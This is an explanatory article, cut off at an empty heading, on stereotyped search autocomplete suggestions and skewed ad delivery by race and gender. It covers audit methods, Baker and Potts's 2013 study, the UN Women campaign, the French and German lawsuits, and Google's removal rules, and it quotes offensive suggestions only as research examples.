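# Ethnic and gender bias in search autocomplete and online ad delivery

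## How search suggestions and online ads are chosen, and how outsiders test them

Search autocomplete suggests ways to finish a query while the user is still typing it. Online ad delivery is the step in which a website or app decides which users will see an ad. Both run automatically and learn from what people type and click. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers and campaigners showed that widely used search engines completed questions about ethnic groups and women with stereotypes, and that ads for arrest records, jobs and housing reached people unequally by race and gender. These were among the first measured cases of bias in automated systems of this kind already in use.

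The findings were easier to establish than their causes. A stereotyped suggestion may reflect what many people search for, or it may persist because the search engine keeps offering it. A job ad may reach mostly men because the employer asked for men, because the platform predicted that men would click on it, or because other advertisers were paying more to reach women. Much of the argument over these cases is about which explanation is correct, and who is responsible depends on the answer.

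### Where a suggestion comes from

Autocomplete draws on the record of earlier searches. When someone types the start of a query, called the prefix, the software looks up common past queries that match it. Google says its suggestions, which it calls predictions, reflect real searches but also depend on the language of the query, the place it comes from, rising interest in a topic and the user's own past searches. It gives examples in a longer post. People who type "driving test" in California and in Ontario get different suggestions, down to the Canadian spelling of "centre". Typing the name of a basketball team that has just beaten a rival may bring up a suggestion about that game, although searches for the team itself are probably more common. Where few people have ever typed a long query in full, the system may complete only the last part of it. The list is therefore not a ranking of the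 most popular searches, and Google warns against comparing it with one.

Engineers at the retailer Walmart describe their own system in more detail in *Synthetic Prefixes to Mitigate Bias in Real-Time Neural Query Autocomplete* (Rajan, Verma and Liu, 2025). They explain that an autocomplete system usually estimates how popular each possible query is from past frequency, retrieves the queries that match the prefix, and then re-ranks them using context such as the device or the previous search. Walmart's version retrieves 50 candidates and passes them to a small neural network, a model that learns from examples how much weight to give each signal. The examples come from logs in which a shopper saw a list of queries and picked one. The picked query counts as the right answer, and the others count as wrong.

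Such logs are skewed because people tend to click whatever is near the top of a list, a problem engineers call presentation bias. A query that the system ranked high last month collects more clicks, those clicks enter the training data, and the system ranks the query high again. Conversely, a query that is never suggested collects no clicks on the suggestion list. Rajan and colleagues give the example of "black leather jacket", which shoppers typed in full but the suggestion list had not offered. To correct for this, they took queries that people had typed without help from autocomplete, cut them down to plausible prefixes such as "black l", and mixed these artificial examples with the real clicks. In a live test, the new ranker improved the average position of the query that shoppers chose by a little over 1 percent on a standard score. The test compared the whole new ranker with an older,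 simpler one, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the artificial examples.

This loop can make shopping suggestions less useful, but for queries about people it can keep a slur in circulation. Hiemstra (2020), in *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions*, calls this a "destructive feedback loop" because users may select an offensive suggestion only because it confuses or stuns them, and that choice counts in the log like any other. His examples include Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, who sued Google in 2012 because searches for her name brought up words such as "escort". Haak and Schaer (2022), in *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, add that press attention to her case led more people to search for and click on the same suggestions. That account is plausible, but the size of the effect is hard to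 judge because Google's explanations do not cover how it counts a search that began as a click on a suggestion.

Search suggestions can also come from sources other than past queries. Hiemstra built them from the clickable text of links on web pages and tested both sources on a log of AOL searches from 2006. A list of suggestions scored 1 when the query the user finally entered came first, 0.5 when it came second, and so on. After one typed word, past queries did slightly better, averaging 0.271 against 0.251 for link text. After two words, link text was ahead, at 0.415 against 0.354. Hiemstra notes that people can manipulate links too, but the result makes it harder to argue that suggestions must rely on other users' searches for technical reasons.

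Google also applies removal rules to the suggestions it selects. Its automated systems are designed to catch suggestions that are violent, sexually explicit, hateful, disparaging or dangerous, along with those unlikely to lead to reliable pages, such as rumours after a news event. Staff then remove violations that the software missed, together with close variants. Special rules apply to elections, medical claims and accusations of serious wrongdoing, and since 2016 a stricter rule has covered suggestions about named individuals. These rules affect only the suggestions, so a user can still type the whole query and get the usual results.

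### How an ad reaches a person

An advertiser on Facebook first submits the ad's text and images, a choice of audience, and the terms on which it will pay, according to *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019), a study that tested Facebook's ad system from outside. Choosing the audience is called ad targeting. An advertiser can select people by age, place or interests, upload a list of particular people, or ask Facebook to find users similar to those on such a list. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the targeting and could be shown the ad.

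Ad delivery is the platform's choice of which eligible people see an ad. Each time a user scrolls to a spot where an ad can go, the platform holds an auction among the ads whose eligible audience includes that user. An advertiser therefore competes in many separate auctions, each for one user and against different competitors, rather than buying an audience at a fixed price.

The highest bid does not always win. Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, ranks the competing ads by what it calls total value. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

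**total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality**

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely the user is to click or otherwise respond. Ad quality is a score for the ad's content. Multiplying the bid by the estimated action rate converts a price per click into a price per showing. An advertiser who will pay $1 for a click from someone with a 2% chance of clicking is in effect offering two cents to show the ad once. In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Meta researchers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) write the same sum as the monetary value of a showing to the advertiser plus a "quality bid". Google ranks search ads in a comparable way. Its *The ad auction* lists factors including bids, the quality of the ad and the website, the strength of the competition and the context of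 the search.

On Meta's platforms, advertisers generally set a budget and Meta bids for each user on their behalf, so the phrase "advertiser's bid" overstates their control. According to Imana and colleagues, Meta's machine learning controls all the values in the formula, and advertisers can see none of them. Advertisers still choose the ad, the audience, the objective (such as clicks or sales) and the budget.

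A hypothetical example shows how this arrangement can produce unequal results that nobody chose. An employer advertises a job to all adults in a city, with a bid of $1 per click and a quality score of zero. One man and one woman open the app, and in each auction the job ad competes with one other ad.

| What differs | Viewer | Predicted click rate | Total value of job ad | Total value of rival | Job ad wins? |
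|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Man | 2% | $0.020 | $0.016 | Yes |
| Prediction | Woman | 1.5% | $0.015 | $0.016 | No |
| Price | Man | 2% | $0.020 | $0.016 | Yes |
| Price | Woman | 2% | $0.020 | $0.022 | No |

In the upper half of the table, the competition is the same for both viewers, and the woman misses the ad because the platform considers her less likely to click. In the lower half, the platform considers both equally likely to click, and she misses it because another advertiser, perhaps a cosmetics company, puts a higher value on her attention. The employer's targeting was neutral in both cases, and its report would show the same result, that the ad went to a man. Each auction has a single winner, so a modest difference in the inputs decides the whole outcome. Over thousands of auctions against rivals of varying value, that difference would skew the percentages of men and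 women who see the ad. The employer's bid also matters, since $1.20 would win all four auctions.

The 1.5% in the example could be accurate. In *Into the Unknown*, a study of a state government's ads on Google, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) name baseline engagement as a cause of uneven delivery, along with predicted relevance and competition. If women really click on a certain ad less often, an accurate prediction will still steer the ad away from them, and correcting the imbalance will reduce the advertiser's clicks. A low prediction may also persist because a platform that shows the ad only to men collects no clicks from women that could raise the estimate, just as a shopping site collects no clicks on a suggestion it never offers.

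### Skew, discrimination and harm

Skew is the gap between the make-up of the people shown an ad and that of the eligible audience. Measuring it does not establish fault. Timmaraju and colleagues calculate it by subtracting each group's share of the eligible audience from its share of the showings, adding up the sizes of the differences, and halving the total. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but men get 40% of the showings and women 60%, each difference is 0.1 and the result is 0.1. This means one showing in ten would have to move from women to men to restore the balance. Meta adopted this measure for the system it built to reduce skew. Its baseline weights each eligible person by how many ads of any kind that person has recently seen, so heavy users of the app count for more than occasional ones.

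To interpret a figure for skew, one also needs to know whether it is based on impressions or reach. An impression is one showing of an ad to one user, while reach is the number of different people who saw the ad at least once. If 50 men see a job ad once each and 10 women see it five times each, impressions are split evenly, but the ad has reached five times as many men as women. Ali and colleagues measured reach on Facebook, whereas Meta's own measure counts impressions.

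Bias is the broader term, meaning a systematic tendency to treat or depict one group less favourably than another. Engineers also use it for any systematic distortion, as in presentation bias. Few people would object to some kinds of skew, such as an ad for bodybuilding equipment going mostly to men, but United States law prohibits discrimination in advertising for housing, employment and credit.

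In discrimination law, disparate impact means a neutral-looking practice that burdens a protected group more than others. European law calls it indirect discrimination. Because it does not depend on intent, it could in principle cover an employer or platform that never meant to exclude anyone. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal ban on job discrimination, applies a rule of thumb to hiring: if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate, the practice deserves scrutiny. By analogy, a job ad that reached 50% of eligible men and 30% of eligible women would have a ratio of 60%, well below the threshold. Such a ratio would not settle whether the employer had a lawful reason for the practice, or whether the law covers ad delivery at all.

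Researchers also distinguish two kinds of harm. Representational harm comes from depicting a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, as when a search engine completes a question about an ethnic group with an insult. Allocative harm comes from giving a group less of an opportunity or resource, as when women do not see a job ad. Corpus and Koenecke extend allocative harm to include information about public services, citing a Californian campaign for a food benefit whose ads consistently under-reached Spanish speakers. In practice, the two kinds of harm can overlap. Hiemstra mentions a man in Japan who could not find work because search suggestions for his name linked him to crimes he had no part in. A court ordered Google to disable the suggestions. Ads that hint at an arrest record can also cause both harms, since they demean the person named and may deprive that person of a job.

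### Testing from outside

An external audit is a test of a system by outsiders who control the inputs and record the outputs without seeing the code. In an internal audit, a company examines its own product. Outsiders may work with or without the company's agreement. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing, describes its own audit as uninvited. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, describes the procedure, which is similar across platforms. Auditors choose a question and design user profiles and sequences of actions to help answer it. People or automated accounts carry out those actions while the auditors record what the platform shows them. The auditors then look for differences in what was shown.

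The obvious way to test autocomplete is to type the start of a query and record the suggestions, but each query returns at most about ten. Haak and Schaer got more by adding each letter of the alphabet to the query in turn, which gives up to 270 suggestions, and then entering every suggestion as a new query. Starting from the names of 55 German politicians, they collected 21,407 suggestions from Google over two days in February 2022. They also had to remove suggestions about other subjects, because one minister shared a surname with a town and another had the same name as a famous footballer.

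To test ad delivery, auditors buy ads using only the features open to any advertiser, then read the platform's reports on who saw them. A single ad is hard to interpret, because a shortage of women in its audience might come from the platform's predictions or from the prices rivals were paying that day. Auditors therefore often run two ads at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, so that market conditions affect both alike. Some audits of social media feeds now use automated accounts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment on the social network X with 1,120 accounts run by language models. The researchers varied the age, gender or location that the platform could observe and kept each persona's behaviour fixed. The platform responded differently to the same change for different types of user,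 so an average over all users could have hidden the effect.

Such tests can show how a system behaves, but they give much weaker evidence of why. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites a review of 176 audit studies, only one of which had inspected source code directly. Bekavac and Mayer examined the code that X has published for its feed and found 13 points where the running system depends on something missing from the release, such as a model or a list of settings. In other places the logic is public but the numbers are uncertain. For instance, the code lowers the weight of posts from accounts that the viewer does not follow, with a default factor of 0.75 that the live system may override. Similarly, outsiders can know Meta's auction formula but not the values that go into it. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request non-public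 data from the largest platforms. It does not mention source code, although nothing in the relevant article rules it out.

Google's suggestions also depend partly on trending interest and location, so two people who type the same letters on different days or in different cities may see different lists. Collecting suggestions repeatedly over months captures these changes but mixes together suggestions that no user saw at the same time. A quick snapshot, such as Haak and Schaer's, avoids this problem but may catch an unusual week. Larger redesigns are harder to account for. In May 2026 Google began to introduce a new search box that, according to Google's *A new era for AI Search*, offers AI-powered suggestions "that go beyond autocomplete". Findings about the older lists may not apply to it.

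Outsiders have particular trouble testing for racial bias in ad delivery because platforms rarely report race. Facebook lets advertisers break down an ad's results by age, gender and location, among other categories, but not by race. Ali and colleagues worked around this with public voter records from North Carolina, which state each voter's race. They uploaded an audience in which all the voters from one set of regions were white and all those from another set were Black, so Facebook's results by region also showed the results by race. They used a second audience with the regions swapped to check that geography was not producing the result. The researchers could not classify the roughly 10% of showings that fell outside the chosen regions.

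Only a few American states publish voter files that include race. Elsewhere auditors estimate it, commonly from surname and address, and the estimates are often wrong. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) shows that these errors can hide real skew in a paired-ad test. For example, if a platform shows an ad to 50% of the white people in an audience and 30% of the Black people, and one in five people in each labelled group is mislabelled, then 46% of those labelled white and 34% of those labelled Black will see the ad, because each labelled group includes some people from the other. The measured gap is 12 percentage points instead of 20, which may be indistinguishable from chance in a small sample. Imana and colleagues propose a correction that uses known error rates, and they tested it on simulated ads, where they could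 set the true skew in advance. Without such a correction, an audit that uses inferred race provides weaker evidence when it finds no skew than when it finds skew.

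## Google's completions of questions about social groups, 2013

Autocomplete is easier to test than ad delivery, because anyone can type half a question and record the suggestions. Paul Baker and Amanda Potts, language researchers at Lancaster University in England, did this for a dozen social groups. *Why do white people have thin lips?* (Baker and Potts, 2013) reported that Google completed many of the questions with stereotypes, and that the kind of stereotype varied by group. That October, UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, released advertisements showing Google's suggestions about women. The advertisements spread quickly online, but the study is much stronger evidence.

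### Questions about twelve groups

Baker and Potts typed the opening of a question followed by the name of a group, and recorded how Google completed it. *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (Leidinger and Rogers, 2024), which adapted the design for language models, lists twelve openings: "why", "how", "what" and "where" followed by "do" or "should", and "why", "how", "what" and "when" followed by "are". Baker's summary, *In the press*, also mentions the yes-or-no openings "do gay people" and "should jews". The groups included black, white and Asian people, Muslims, Jews, Christians, gay people, lesbians and men. As a control, the researchers used the word "people" in place of a group name.

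The researchers searched the British version of Google in English. The journal accepted the paper on 21 June 2012, according to Cardiff University's record, so the searches took place at least ten months before the press covered them in May 2013. They collected 2,690 questions, or about 224 per group. At ten suggestions per search, this took at least 269 searches.

*Don't be Evil?*, a release from the journal's publisher, lists what Google offered after "why do gay": "men have high voices", "men get aids", "men lisp", "people exist" and "talk funny". Asking why gay men lisp assumes that they do, while asking whether they lisp leaves the answer open. Many of the openings that Baker and Potts used lead to questions with such assumptions, and a user who accepts one of these suggestions also accepts its assumption.

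The researchers then sorted the questions by the quality each mentioned, such as appearance, behaviour or sexual attitudes, and noted which were negative. The results differed by group.

| Term typed | What stood out in the suggestions |
|---|---|
| "People" (control) | Proportionally the most negative questions, mostly about why people do hurtful things |
| Black people | A high share of negative questions, many of them stereotypes |
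| Gay people | A high share of negative questions, many of them stereotypes |
| Men | A high share of negative questions |
| Muslims and Jewish people | Questions about appearance or behaviour |
| White people | Questions about sexual attitudes |

The control result makes it hard to treat the share of negative questions as a measure of prejudice. People often turn to a search engine with a grievance or a worry, so many questions are negative even when they name no group. The questions about black and gay people differ in their content. A question about why gay men have high voices attributes a trait to a group and sets that group apart, whereas one about why people hurt each other concerns everyone.

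The results for men also complicate Baker and Potts's worry that minorities and groups with a history of oppression attracted the most stereotypes, because men fit neither description. Many people who type "why do men" may be complaining about one man in particular, which could explain these results, though a list of suggestions is not enough to confirm this. White people were also stereotyped, as the paper's title shows.

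The counts are limited because each suggestion counts once, however many people had typed it, and because the coding depends on a reader's judgement of tone. That judgement can be difficult. For example, "why do gay people exist" could come from someone hostile or from a student of evolution. Baker and Potts also warned that English searches on the British site could reveal only "western (Anglo-centric) stereotypes". More than a decade later, in *Examining racial stereotypes in YouTube autocomplete suggestions*, Ha, Kong and Jhaver (2025) examined YouTube's suggestions about four racial groups and found that appearance was again one of the main contexts in which race came up.

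Baker and Potts proposed that Google should let users flag a suggestion as offensive, and should remove or hide it once complaints reached a certain level. In *Beyond 'auto-complete search forms'*, a post for a Lancaster research centre, Potts argued that if users had supplied the suggestions, the same users could help to moderate them. Flagging of this kind now exists, but few people know about it. *Users Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (Information Matters, 2026) describes a study whose participants thought flagging valuable and wanted to hear what became of their reports. All of them agreed that popular search engines make the option hard to find.

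### The UN Women advertisements

The advertising agency Memac Ogilvy & Mather Dubai made the campaign from real Google searches dated 9 March 2013, according to UN Women (2013). Each advertisement showed a woman's face with the search text over her mouth, as if to silence her. Global Voices' *'Women Should Be Submissive', and Other Google Autocomplete Suggestions* (2013) lists the four openings as "women cannot", "women shouldn't", "women should" and "women need to". For "women should", Adweek recorded the completions "stay at home", "be slaves", "be in the kitchen" and "not speak in church".

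UN Women presented the searches as evidence of how widespread sexism is. The agency's head of art went further, saying they highlighted "popular opinions across the world wide web" (The Next Web, 2013). The searches show only that Google offered these phrases on one day to someone searching in the United States. They do not establish how many people hold the opinions or whether women fare worse than other groups.

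The campaign did not compare its results with searches about men. A writer for Sociology Lens typed the same openings for men and reported the results in *Autocompletes of Sexism and Inequality*. Google suggested that men "should" be allowed to hit women and "shouldn't" marry or wear flip-flops. "Cannot be trusted" came up for both sexes, but other completions differed. Women "cannot" be pastors or teach men, while men "cannot" be feminists. Most of the prohibitions for men concerned clothes, marriage and feelings, while several of those for women would keep them out of a job or a public role. This difference supports the campaign's message better than its advertisements did.

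The words typed into the search box also affected the suggestions. David Karger, a reader of Global Voices, objected that a query about what women should or should not do will find people laying down rules for women. When he typed "women can", he got "women can preach", "women can vote" and "women can have it all". Tetyana Bohdanova, replying for Global Voices, agreed that Google was not a final authority on public opinion and said the searches were better evidence of which points people were arguing about. But Karger's objection does not hold in every language. In Danish, "women can" and "women cannot" brought up the same list, and the German suggestions for "woman can" included several beginning with "cannot".

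Matt McGee raised a different problem in Search Engine Land's *Are Google Searches The Best Way To Highlight Discrimination Against Women?* A search record doesn't show why the person searched. Someone who types that women should not be bishops may be a student looking up which churches bar them. McGee also noted that Google usually showed ten suggestions and the advertisements only four, which would mean that the agency had picked the worst. But Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018), in *The Search Suggestion Effect*, give four as Google's default on computers for some years in the 2010s, so the agency may have printed the whole list.

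A suggestion's rank is also a poor guide to how often people search for it. Suppose that a billion searches in one month include 1,000 that begin "women should", and that 200 of those continue "stay at home". If no other ending is as frequent, "women should stay at home" is the top suggestion, even though it accounts for only one search in five million.

Global Voices repeated the exercise between 19 and 25 October 2013, asking its contributors to search in their own languages. The results, in twelve languages, make it unlikely that the American list was a fluke. In Italy, women "should" stay at home and in the kitchen, and in Chile they "should not" work or drive. Some completions contradicted each other. The French ones had women staying at home, working and voting, and women "should" preach in Puerto Rico but "should not" in Chile. The contributors chose among similar phrases and reported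 what struck them, so this too is a collection of examples, although a broader one. The text with UN Women's follow-up video, *The Autocomplete Truth* (2013), urged viewers to try the search themselves.

### The defence that suggestions only mirror users

The campaign treated suggestions as a picture of what the public thinks, and Google defended itself similarly. Hollander, in *Have We Made Google Sexist?*, quotes the company's reply to an Italian ruling on a suggestion that linked a man's name to fraud. Google argued that it should not be liable for the terms because algorithms predicted them from "searches from previous users, not by Google itself". Leidinger and Rogers recall that search engines once described offensive results as "organic". Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021) relied on the same idea in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, collecting stereotypes from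 search suggestions because people tend to give more politically correct answers when asked directly.

Baker and Potts accepted much of this. They suggested that users may have "taught stereotypes to search engines" through the questions they typed. Potts complained that Mail Online had reversed the finding by asking whether Google was making people racist, when the paper argued that users may have made Google racist. But Baker and Potts also described a loop, which Hiemstra later called destructive, in which popular suggestions attract the clicks that keep them on the list. They had no access to Google's logs, so they inferred the loop from how the feature worked. If they were right, the suggestions partly reflect what earlier suggestions prompted people to choose.

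An experiment by the psychologist Robert Epstein, reported in *Can Search Suggestions Impact What We Search for Online* (2017), gives some idea of how strong the effect could be. Participants saw mock searches about the two candidates for US vice-president in 2016 and could pick one of four suggestions or type their own query. Each search had two versions, identical except that one included a negative suggestion, such as "Tim Kaine scandal", where the other had a neutral one. The negative suggestion drew about 40% of the clicks, twice what chance would give and about five times as many as the neutral one. Among undecided voters, it drew more than ten times as many as the neutral one.

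A ratio of that size would soon distort a record of searches. For example, 100 people a week might type an offensive question in full while another 100 type a neutral one with the same opening. Google then shows both questions to users who have typed only the opening, and 300 of them accept a suggestion, choosing the offensive question five times as often as the neutral one. If Google counts accepted suggestions like other searches, the week's log would hold 350 offensive questions and 150 neutral ones, although equal numbers of people wanted to ask each. Epstein's subjects were choosing among items about politicians, so the ratio for questions about ethnic groups could well be different, but the log would be distorted in the same direction wherever people find the nastier suggestion more tempting.

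Autocomplete also shows people questions they would never have asked. The British journalist Carole Cadwalladr, who drew attention to the suggestion "are Jews evil" in 2016, said she had never thought of asking that question. Google provides questions as well as answers, according to an essay from Santa Clara University about her case. Baker and Potts thought that people who already hold a stereotype might feel their attitudes were validated by seeing the question on a reputable page. The suggestion also shows them that other people have asked the same question.

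Google's suggestions come from what users type, but the company also helps choose which ones to show, to whom and when. The defence that autocomplete mirrors its users leaves out this role. Google's removal rules, which it has changed several times, determine what may appear, and Leidinger and Rogers observe that search engines were patching the worst suggestions while calling the results organic. Choenni and colleagues collected suggestions from Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo and found the most offensive ones on Yahoo. Different users may explain part of that gap, but different filtering is at least as likely. In *When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?* (2020), published by Microsoft, which runs its own search engine, industry researchers Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai acknowledge that bad suggestions can reinforce stereotypes and nudge users in undesirable directions.

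### Whether suggestions change what people believe

Baker and Potts did not claim that people who read a stereotyped suggestion come to believe it. Potts stressed that they had not studied how audiences respond, and cited the cultural theorist Stuart Hall's argument that audiences may accept a message, resist it or take a position in between. Baker thought that younger or uncritical users might absorb the stereotypes. In the paper, they also raised a milder worry that some people would fail to recognise a stereotype and repeat it elsewhere.

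Baker and Potts asked whether the pages behind such questions confirm or refute the stereotype. Nic Subtirelu, a doctoral student at Georgia State University, followed the links for "why do black people have big lips". In a passage quoted by Potts, Subtirelu reports finding sources that academics would not consider credible, but whose writers mostly tried to answer honestly and often admitted that the question overgeneralised. Subtirelu also found traces of white supremacist pseudoscience, and advised opponents of racism to write pages that would appear in the results for these questions.

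Later experiments show that the wording of a query can affect opinions through the results it returns. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied searches worded so narrowly that they mainly return support for one side. People randomly assigned to see results for "nuclear energy is good" felt better about nuclear energy than those who saw results for "nuclear energy is bad", as Scientific American reported. People who saw results for the health benefits of caffeine were more likely to choose a caffeinated drink than people who saw results for its risks. Telling people that their search terms were biased had only a small effect, while changing the search engine to return broader results helped more. A suggestion like "why do gay men lisp" is also a narrow query, so the experiments give reason to expect that accepting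 it would affect opinions, though Subtirelu's links show that a loaded question can also lead to a correction.

Suggestions may influence people who never accept them. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social questions while an AI writing tool offered slanted ways to finish their sentences. The writers' attitudes moved towards the tool's position, both in their text and in a survey afterwards. Most of them did not notice the slant, and warning them about it before or after did not reduce the shift. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, attitudes shifted even when the analysis included people who had not accepted the suggestions. This is strong evidence that suggestions can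 change attitudes, but the participants were composing arguments, which takes much longer than typing three words into a search box.

After studying clicks, Epstein's group turned to opinions. *The search suggestion effect (SSE)* (Epstein, Aries and colleagues, 2024) reported experiments, again on politics, that tested how far search suggestions could shift opinions and votes. The closest evidence on beliefs about gender is a study mentioned in *Online search algorithms reflect – and perpetuate – gender bias* (Reynolds, 2022), in which skewed image results changed people's beliefs about how many men and women did a job. None of these experiments showed searchers stereotyped completions about women or an ethnic group and measured their beliefs before and after, which would directly test the fear that Baker and Potts's work raised in the press. The existing evidence makes some effect likely,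 particularly on people with no firm view, but gives no basis for estimating its size.

### Later studies of gender in suggestions

Roy and Ayalon (2020), in *Age and gender stereotypes reflected in Google's "autocomplete" function*, studied gender together with age, which neither Baker and Potts nor the UN Women campaign had done. They entered 720 search terms about older men and older women into the American version of Google and grouped the suggestions into themes drawn from the suggestions themselves. Suggestions about older men were mainly about romance and sexuality, while those about older women centred on changes in the body and on sexual and reproductive health. A count of negative suggestions could easily have missed this contrast, which can amount to a stereotype even if neither list contains an insult. Roy and Ayalon argued that such suggestions can spread stereotypes through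 incidental learning, in which people pick up an association while attending to something else.

Baker and Potts had hoped to see their test done in other languages, and Al-Abbas, Haider and Hussein (2020) did it in Arabic in *Google Autocomplete Search Algorithms and the Arabs' Perspectives on Gender*. Using Google's Egyptian version, they typed the Arabic for "how", "why", "what" and a word that opens yes-or-no questions, each followed by the word for man, men, woman or women. They searched both common spellings of the singular "woman", with and without the mark for a glottal stop. Each search gave ten suggestions. Removing duplicates left 80 questions about men and 110 about women.

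The most common assumptions were that men cheat and lie, but also that they are emotionally strong, are cleverer than women, and want sons and several wives. Women were assumed to be scheming, materialistic, emotional and sensitive. As in Baker and Potts's English data, many suggestions about men were unflattering, so counting insults alone would not show which sex was portrayed more negatively. Al-Abbas and colleagues treat the results as evidence of how Arabs see gender. That is a large step from one country's suggestions and four question words, and it relies on the assumption Google has used in its own defence, that autocomplete mirrors its users.

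All these studies named men or women in the query and examined how Google completed it. *Fire Dragon and Unicorn Princess* (2022) instead entered the names of children's products into the search boxes of the retailers Amazon and Target and counted how often the completions added a gender, as when one shopping site completed "cars for" as "cars for boys". This design avoids Karger's complaint that the auditor's opening words invite the stereotype, because any mention of boys or girls comes from the retailer's software.

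## Filtering offensive search suggestions, and what the filters miss

Google now blocks many suggestions like those Baker and Potts recorded. For years it had described autocomplete as a reflection of what people search for, but it changed its approach under pressure from lawsuits and press reports. Its filters cover some groups much better than others. Audits show that they block almost every stereotyped question about gay people, while those about women, men and age groups still appear.

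### The French and German cases

In April 2012, SOS Racisme and other French anti-racism groups sued Google because its French site often suggested "juif", meaning "Jew" or "Jewish", to people who typed a public figure's name. According to The Local (2012), autocomplete offered the word because users frequently searched to find out whether a politician or actor was Jewish. JTA's *French groups drop suit against Google* (2012) gives the media owner Rupert Murdoch as an example. Murdoch is not Jewish, so the suggestion reflected users' curiosity rather than fact.

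French law forbids recording a person's ethnicity in a database. The groups that sued Google argued that its suggestions amounted to an "ethnic file" but described the breach as unintentional, according to The Times of Israel's *Lawsuit dropped as Google reaches deal over 'Jew' searches*. The argument stretched the idea of a database, since the suggestions came from users' searches rather than from any record of who was Jewish. But anyone could have compiled a rough list, with many errors, by typing in famous names and noting which ones brought up the word "Jew".

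On 23 May a judge agreed to appoint a mediator, and in June the parties settled on confidential terms, without a ruling. Google promised to work with the groups against racism and antisemitism but did not say whether it would change autocomplete. The Local reported in *Google reaches deal over 'Jew' searches* that Google.fr was still offering "Jew" as a top suggestion for the new French president, François Hollande, when news of the deal came out. The research group AlgorithmWatch later wrote in *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* that Google had agreed to drop the word, but the 2012 press reports do not confirm this.

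The German case did produce a ruling, though it concerned one man rather than a group. He ran a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics online, and Google's German site suggested "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud) after his name. Two courts in Cologne rejected his claim, but the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, overturned their decisions on 14 May 2013. It held that users expect a real connection between a name and the words suggested beside it, so a suggestion can be a false statement about a person. It also treated the suggestions as Google's own content, because Google's software produces them.

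The court ruled that a search engine need not check its suggestions in advance, but becomes liable if someone notifies it of an unlawful suggestion and it fails to act. The case went back to Cologne, where the appeal court in 2014 ordered Google to stop suggesting "Scientology" but awarded the man no compensation.

The ruling weakened the defence that suggestions only reflect what users search for, at least in Germany. It was most useful to named people who found false suggestions about themselves and could report them. A question such as "are Jews evil" names no individual, so members of an insulted group had no obvious way to use the ruling.

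### The reports of December 2016

Google changed how it handled suggestions about whole groups after Carole Cadwalladr reported in December 2016 that it completed "are Jews" with "evil". Google removed the suggestion within days. Other Guardian journalists then reported that many suggestions seemed to favour right-wing views, as Hendrix and Rand (2023) recall in *Choosing Our Words Carefully*. In their podcast, the researcher Alina Leidinger describes what followed as noticeable patches and "emergency take-downs".

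Removing one phrase does little to stop similar ones. The following year, the first suggestion for "does Islam" was "does Islam permit terrorism", according to the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms. Google promised to keep removing hateful content and adjusting its software. Heidi Beirich of the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks American hate groups, called the algorithm "seriously flawed".

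Google also made two lasting changes. In 2017 it added a link below the search box on computers for reporting suggestions. In 2018 it widened its removal rules, as it explained in a post that year. The old rule covered hateful suggestions about a fixed list of characteristics, including race, religion, gender and age. The new one covered any suggestion that people could reasonably see as hateful or prejudiced towards a group, whether or not the list covered that group. Google also extended its rule on violence to suggestions that glorify or trivialise atrocities or disparage victims.

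According to the same post, the rules are based on the principle that autocomplete should not shock users with unexpected and unwanted suggestions. This is not the same as preventing harm. A familiar stereotype may shock nobody because so many people have heard it, yet seeing it on a search page may still reinforce it.

### Google's removal rules today

Google removes suggestions in seven categories: dangerous, harassing, hateful, sexually explicit and terrorist content, violence and gore, and vulgar language. It treats content as hateful if it judges that the content promotes discrimination or violence against a group, disparages the group, or mainly aims to incite hatred of it. The characteristics covered include race, religion, disability, age, nationality, gender, sexual orientation, immigration status, caste and poverty. These rules are stricter than those for ordinary web results because,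 Google says, users may give more credence to content in special search features, and because predictive features should not offend people unexpectedly.

Four further rules apply only to autocomplete, according to Google:

| Subject | What Google removes |
|---|---|
| Elections | Suggestions that take a side for or against a politician or party, or make claims about voting or the integrity of an election |
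| Health | Claims that could be medically hazardous |
| Named individuals | Disparaging or sensitive terms, including harassment and private information |
| Serious wrongdoing | Accusations against individuals or groups that lack well-established support |

Of these rules, only the one on wrongdoing mentions groups, and it seems to cover a suggestion linking a religion to terrorism. The rule on named individuals goes further than the German court required, because Google tries to block such suggestions before anyone complains.

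Google's software enforces most of these rules, and staff deal with what it misses. Google allows exceptions for artistic, educational, historical and scientific material, and for suggestions that help people follow current events. For example, Google said in its 2018 post that an offensive song title may appear if the suggestion also includes a word such as "lyrics".

Users can report a Google suggestion on a phone by pressing and holding it and choosing "Report this". On a computer, the link is below the search box. Google says it looks at each report but may leave the suggestion in place. YouTube, which Google owns, has a similar link and also doesn't promise removal. People who think a suggestion is illegal must fill in a separate form, the route that matters under the German ruling.

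The complaint threshold that Baker and Potts proposed would have made the outcome easier to predict, but an organised group could have used it to remove suggestions it disliked. Google avoids that risk by leaving the decision to its staff, but outsiders cannot easily check how the staff apply the rules.

### Which stereotypes get through

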